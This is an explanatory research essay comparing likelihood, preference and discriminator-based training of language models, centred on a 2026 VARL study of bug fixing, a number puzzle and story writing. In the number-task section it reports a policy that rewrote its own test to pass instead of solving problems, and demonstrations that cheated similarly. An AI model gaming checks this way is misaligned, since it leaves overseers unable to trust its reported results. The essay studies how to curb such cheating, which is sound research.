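Maximizing likelihood and minimizing distinguishability can lead to different models when no available model fits the data. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of modeling human ages with a uniform distribution from 0 to some maximum. Maximizing likelihood sets the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest person at the time, because any lower value would give that person's age zero probability. But about 17% of the model's samples are then 100 or older, which makes its output easy to recognize as fake. A lower maximum would produce more realistic samples.

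*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error of next-token training doesn't grow with the length of the response if some available model matches the data exactly. Error here is the squared Hellinger distance between the model's distribution over whole responses and the real one. If the best available model has error ε², however, next-token training can end with an error of order ε²H, where H is the number of tokens, up to a constant limit. For a 500-token answer, the error could be hundreds of times that of the best available model.

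They also prove that no training objective that adds up losses token by token can avoid this growth in the worst case. An estimator that compares candidate models on whole sequences does avoid it, but requires a computationally impractical min-max optimization. Adversarial training has the same general form, since it is also a min-max game over whole responses, but the theorem doesn't show that it finds the better model.

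Rohatgi and colleagues give a small student learning from a powerful teacher as one example of a model that can't match its data. Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) has this setup, and its adversarial training improved on fine-tuning with the same teacher's responses. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) reports a similar gain on summaries. Training a reward model to prefer demonstrations to the policy's own samples raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 24% after supervised fine-tuning to 33%. However, the demonstrations came from a larger model that had itself been trained on human preferences, so those preferences had already shaped the target.

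A version of the likelihood argument applies to preferences too. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward model can't contain more information than the comparisons it learned from, and that sampling from the policy creates no new human judgements. The paper proves that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences, reinforcement learning has the same best solution as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. It also proves that one version of self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which treats demonstrations as preferred to the model's own text, on average makes the same updates as supervised fine-tuning.

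Their experiments gave a different result. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts in two ways, using the same comparisons and optimizer. One policy learned directly from the comparisons. The other wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The policy trained on these fresh samples won more often, as judged by GPT-4o. Fresh samples also improved a policy that had already trained on the original comparisons.

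Swamy and colleagues found the most support for the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can then learn a simple rule for judging from limited data, and reinforcement learning only has to search for responses that satisfy it. Consistent with this, reward models much smaller than the policy chose among its summaries almost as well as reward models of the same size as the policy. The explanation could also apply to a discriminator if good and bad imitations are easy to tell apart. Training on a model's own samples can therefore help with either preference or real-versus-fake labels, even though the samples contain no new human information.

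### Where imitation stops

A perfect discriminator stops helping once the policy matches the demonstrations. Suppose r(y) scores the quality of a response y from 0 to 1. The policy's average quality can differ from the demonstrator's by at most the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of responses. As this distance shrinks to zero, so does the difference in average quality. The policy also learns to produce weak responses as often as the demonstrator does.

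Preference comparisons can improve a policy beyond its demonstrator. Suppose a policy copies its demonstrator perfectly and the quality of its responses follows a bell curve. If a judge reliably picks the better of two responses, the chosen responses are on average 0.56 standard deviations better than the demonstrator's. Picking the best of 16 raises the gain to 1.77. Reinforcement learning can then make such responses more common. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends learning from preferences when people find good behaviour hard to demonstrate but easy to recognize.

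The limit on imitation isn't strict in practice. Developers can raise it by keeping only the best demonstrations, although choosing them requires judging their quality. A policy can also outscore its demonstrator, as GAD's largest student did by 0.4 points, with longer answers. Preferences also have limits, because judges can't reward improvements they don't notice and a policy can over-optimize a learned score.

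The classic example of a model surpassing its demonstrators is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The demonstrators were Reddit users who had summarized their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned models on these summaries, collected about 65,000 human comparisons and trained policies on the reward learned from those comparisons. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy won about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

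Labellers also rated summaries on a seven-point scale. They gave the top mark to 23% of the human summaries and 20% of those by the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, so that model had almost matched the summaries it was trained to imitate. The preference-trained model of the same size got the top mark 45% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues list several problems with likelihood training. It doesn't treat an invented fact as worse than a harmless synonym, and it makes the model assign probability to poor demonstrations as well as good ones. Small errors can also accumulate when the model generates text. A discriminator might help with accumulated errors, but even a perfect one would still reward the model for producing poor responses as often as they appear among the demonstrations.

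Quick summaries by Reddit users are fairly easy to beat, though. Stories were much harder in a 2026 experiment that compared a judge's preference with a discriminator.

### Multiplying a test by a discriminator

That experiment comes from Damani and colleagues' work on VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), published in July 2026. VARL combines a pass-or-fail test with a discriminator. A response that fails the test receives a reward of zero, while one that passes receives the discriminator's probability that it is a demonstration.

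The average reward is the pass rate multiplied by the average discriminator score of the passing responses. If those responses are indistinguishable from demonstrations, an ideal discriminator gives each of them 0.5. A policy that passes 60% of the time, and whose passing responses match the demonstrations, has an average reward of 0.30, while one that passes 90% of the time with an average score of 0.2 has an average reward of 0.18.

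Log-odds avoid squashing scores into probabilities, but they would work badly here because they can be negative. A passing response with a probability of 0.12 has log-odds of about −2, so it would get a lower reward than a failing response, which gets zero. Damani and colleagues use the plain probability because it is always positive and can't exceed 1.

They also take several steps to keep the discriminator useful:

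- It trains alone for 20 steps before the policy starts to learn.
- Half of the policy responses it trains on are recent, and half are a random sample of all passing responses so far.
- It updates only when its accuracy on the newest responses falls below 80%, so that it doesn't get too far ahead of the policy.

The experiments compare VARL with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning on each part of the reward alone.

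### Bug fixes and a test that the model can cheat

Damani and colleagues used 22,000 faulty programs, each with a human correction, to train Qwen2.5 7B to fix bugs. A fix succeeded if the program then passed all its tests. They also counted how many tokens each fix added or removed, because human programmers usually change as little as possible.

VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the tests alone. But the policy trained only on the tests often rewrote the whole program, despite an instruction not to, while VARL's changes were about as large as human ones. Supervised fine-tuning and the discriminator alone produced small changes but didn't fix many more bugs. Damani and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations show the size of a change directly but its correctness only implicitly. A discriminator that had learned to recognize correct fixes would have improved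 accuracy by itself.

Another task tested whether a discriminator can discourage cheating. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, then return one file with its solution and another with the test. It could pass by changing the test. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them cheated this way.

When Qwen2.5 3B was trained only to pass the test, it stopped solving the problems and rewrote the test instead. A KL penalty didn't help, and the model cheated more than 96% of the time at all three strengths tried, including zero. VARL reduced cheating to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, almost as high as when the model was trained on a test it couldn't change. With supervised fine-tuning or the discriminator alone, the model rarely cheated but hardly got better at the task.

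The KL penalty probably failed because it adds up differences token by token, and a cheating response can share most of its tokens with an honest one. The discriminator scores the response as a whole. Cheating increased briefly around step 30 of VARL's training and then fell, which Damani and colleagues attribute to the discriminator learning to recognize it as typical of the policy. A fixed judge can't adapt this way. In *Echo-N1* (2025), the reward came from a language model asked whether text was human- or machine-written, and the reward kept rising while the policy's output became strange.

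The result is better than perfect imitation would have produced. If only 1% of the policy's passing responses cheat, compared with 10% of the demonstrations, an ideal discriminator gives cheating responses a 0.91 probability of being demonstrations and honest ones 0.48. It would therefore reward cheating until the policy cheated as often as the demonstrator. VARL may have avoided this because its discriminator was imperfect and updated only when its accuracy dropped. Developers can't count on that, so demonstrations with fewer faults would be safer.

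### Stories for a judge or for a discriminator

The story experiment compares the two signals most directly, because its "test" is a preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read a story by the policy and a human story for the same prompt, and the policy's story passed if Gemini preferred it. This rewarded quality rather than origin, but it wasn't quite the usual preference training, because Gemini never compared two stories by the policy and there was no separate reward model.

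Damani and colleagues used human stories from Reddit that readers had scored highly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 25,000 of them, then trained it with the judge's preference, the discriminator or both. They used GPT-5.5 to judge how often the resulting stories beat human ones on 200 new prompts, and to label 200 stories from each model on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing. Variety is the entropy of these labels, and distance is their average total variation distance from the labels of human stories.

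| Reward | Wins against human stories | Variety | Distance from human stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's preference alone | Slightly above 22% | Lowest | Largest |
| Discriminator alone | Only a marginal gain | Higher than with the judge alone | Small |
| Both (VARL) | 22%, up from 2% | Substantially higher than with the judge alone | Small |

The judge's preference accounted for nearly all the improvement in quality. With 200 prompts, a win rate of 22% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the small difference between VARL and the judge alone may be due to chance.

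Training on the judge's preference also narrowed the policy's style. When the policy was trained on that preference alone, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. GPT-5.5 classed 30% of the policy's stories as overwritten, a fault almost absent with every other method. Increasing the KL penalty kept the stories somewhat closer to human ones, but it lowered the win rate and never brought them as close as VARL did.

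The limit on imitation can't explain why the discriminator added so little quality. A policy that matched the human stories would win 50% of the time, and the policy trained on the discriminator alone was far below that. The policy trained on the judge's preference was also far below 50%, so a signal that could in theory help a model surpass its demonstrators may not even help it match them.

The discriminator also had information about quality. It read a short description of each story, written by Gemini under five headings, including coherence and originality, and Gemini was told to assess these qualities. But the discriminator used the descriptions only to tell human stories from the policy's. Its reward apparently did more to preserve the mix of styles than to improve the writing.

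When the discriminator read full stories instead of these descriptions, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories swung between long and short as the two models reacted to each other. Training became less stable, and the stories passed the judge's test less often. Using descriptions removes many shortcuts like length, but it also lets the developer decide which similarities to human writing count.

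That choice may make VARL's results on variety and distance look better than they are. The discriminator's descriptions covered style, tone and plot, and several of the 15 features also measured these. The features would not detect a loss of variety in, for example, sentence rhythm or favourite phrases.

### Quality and variety

How much the loss of variety matters depends on the use. Someone who wants one good story may not care that the model writes many others in the same ominous tone, but a service that produces thousands of stories would. So would a programmer who has to review a complete rewrite instead of a small correction. In these experiments, VARL added a discriminator and still kept most or all of the gain from the judge or the tests. But it required demonstrations, a second model and careful tuning, and Damani and colleagues say they reduced the instability of adversarial training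 without eliminating it.

How the two rewards are combined also matters. When Damani and colleagues added the rewards instead of multiplying them, bug-fixing results hardly changed, because small edits tend to score well on both. In the number task, the sum still rewarded the policy for passing by cheating, even after the discriminator could detect the cheat. Multiplying the rewards reduced the reward for cheating to almost nothing.

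Developers can also restore variety without a discriminator. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* multiplies each response's quality reward by a score for how much it differs from the others in its group. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) combines pairwise preferences with a reward for differences in meaning within the group. With this method, responses in role-playing tasks formed 30% more clusters on average.

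Methods that reward diversity need no demonstrations, but they reward any difference the diversity score measures. A discriminator favours the proportions in the demonstrations, so if 10% of human stories are ominous, it discourages the policy from writing a much larger share of ominous stories. Damani and colleagues didn't compare VARL with a diversity reward, so it's unclear whether matching human proportions produces better stories than rewarding variety.
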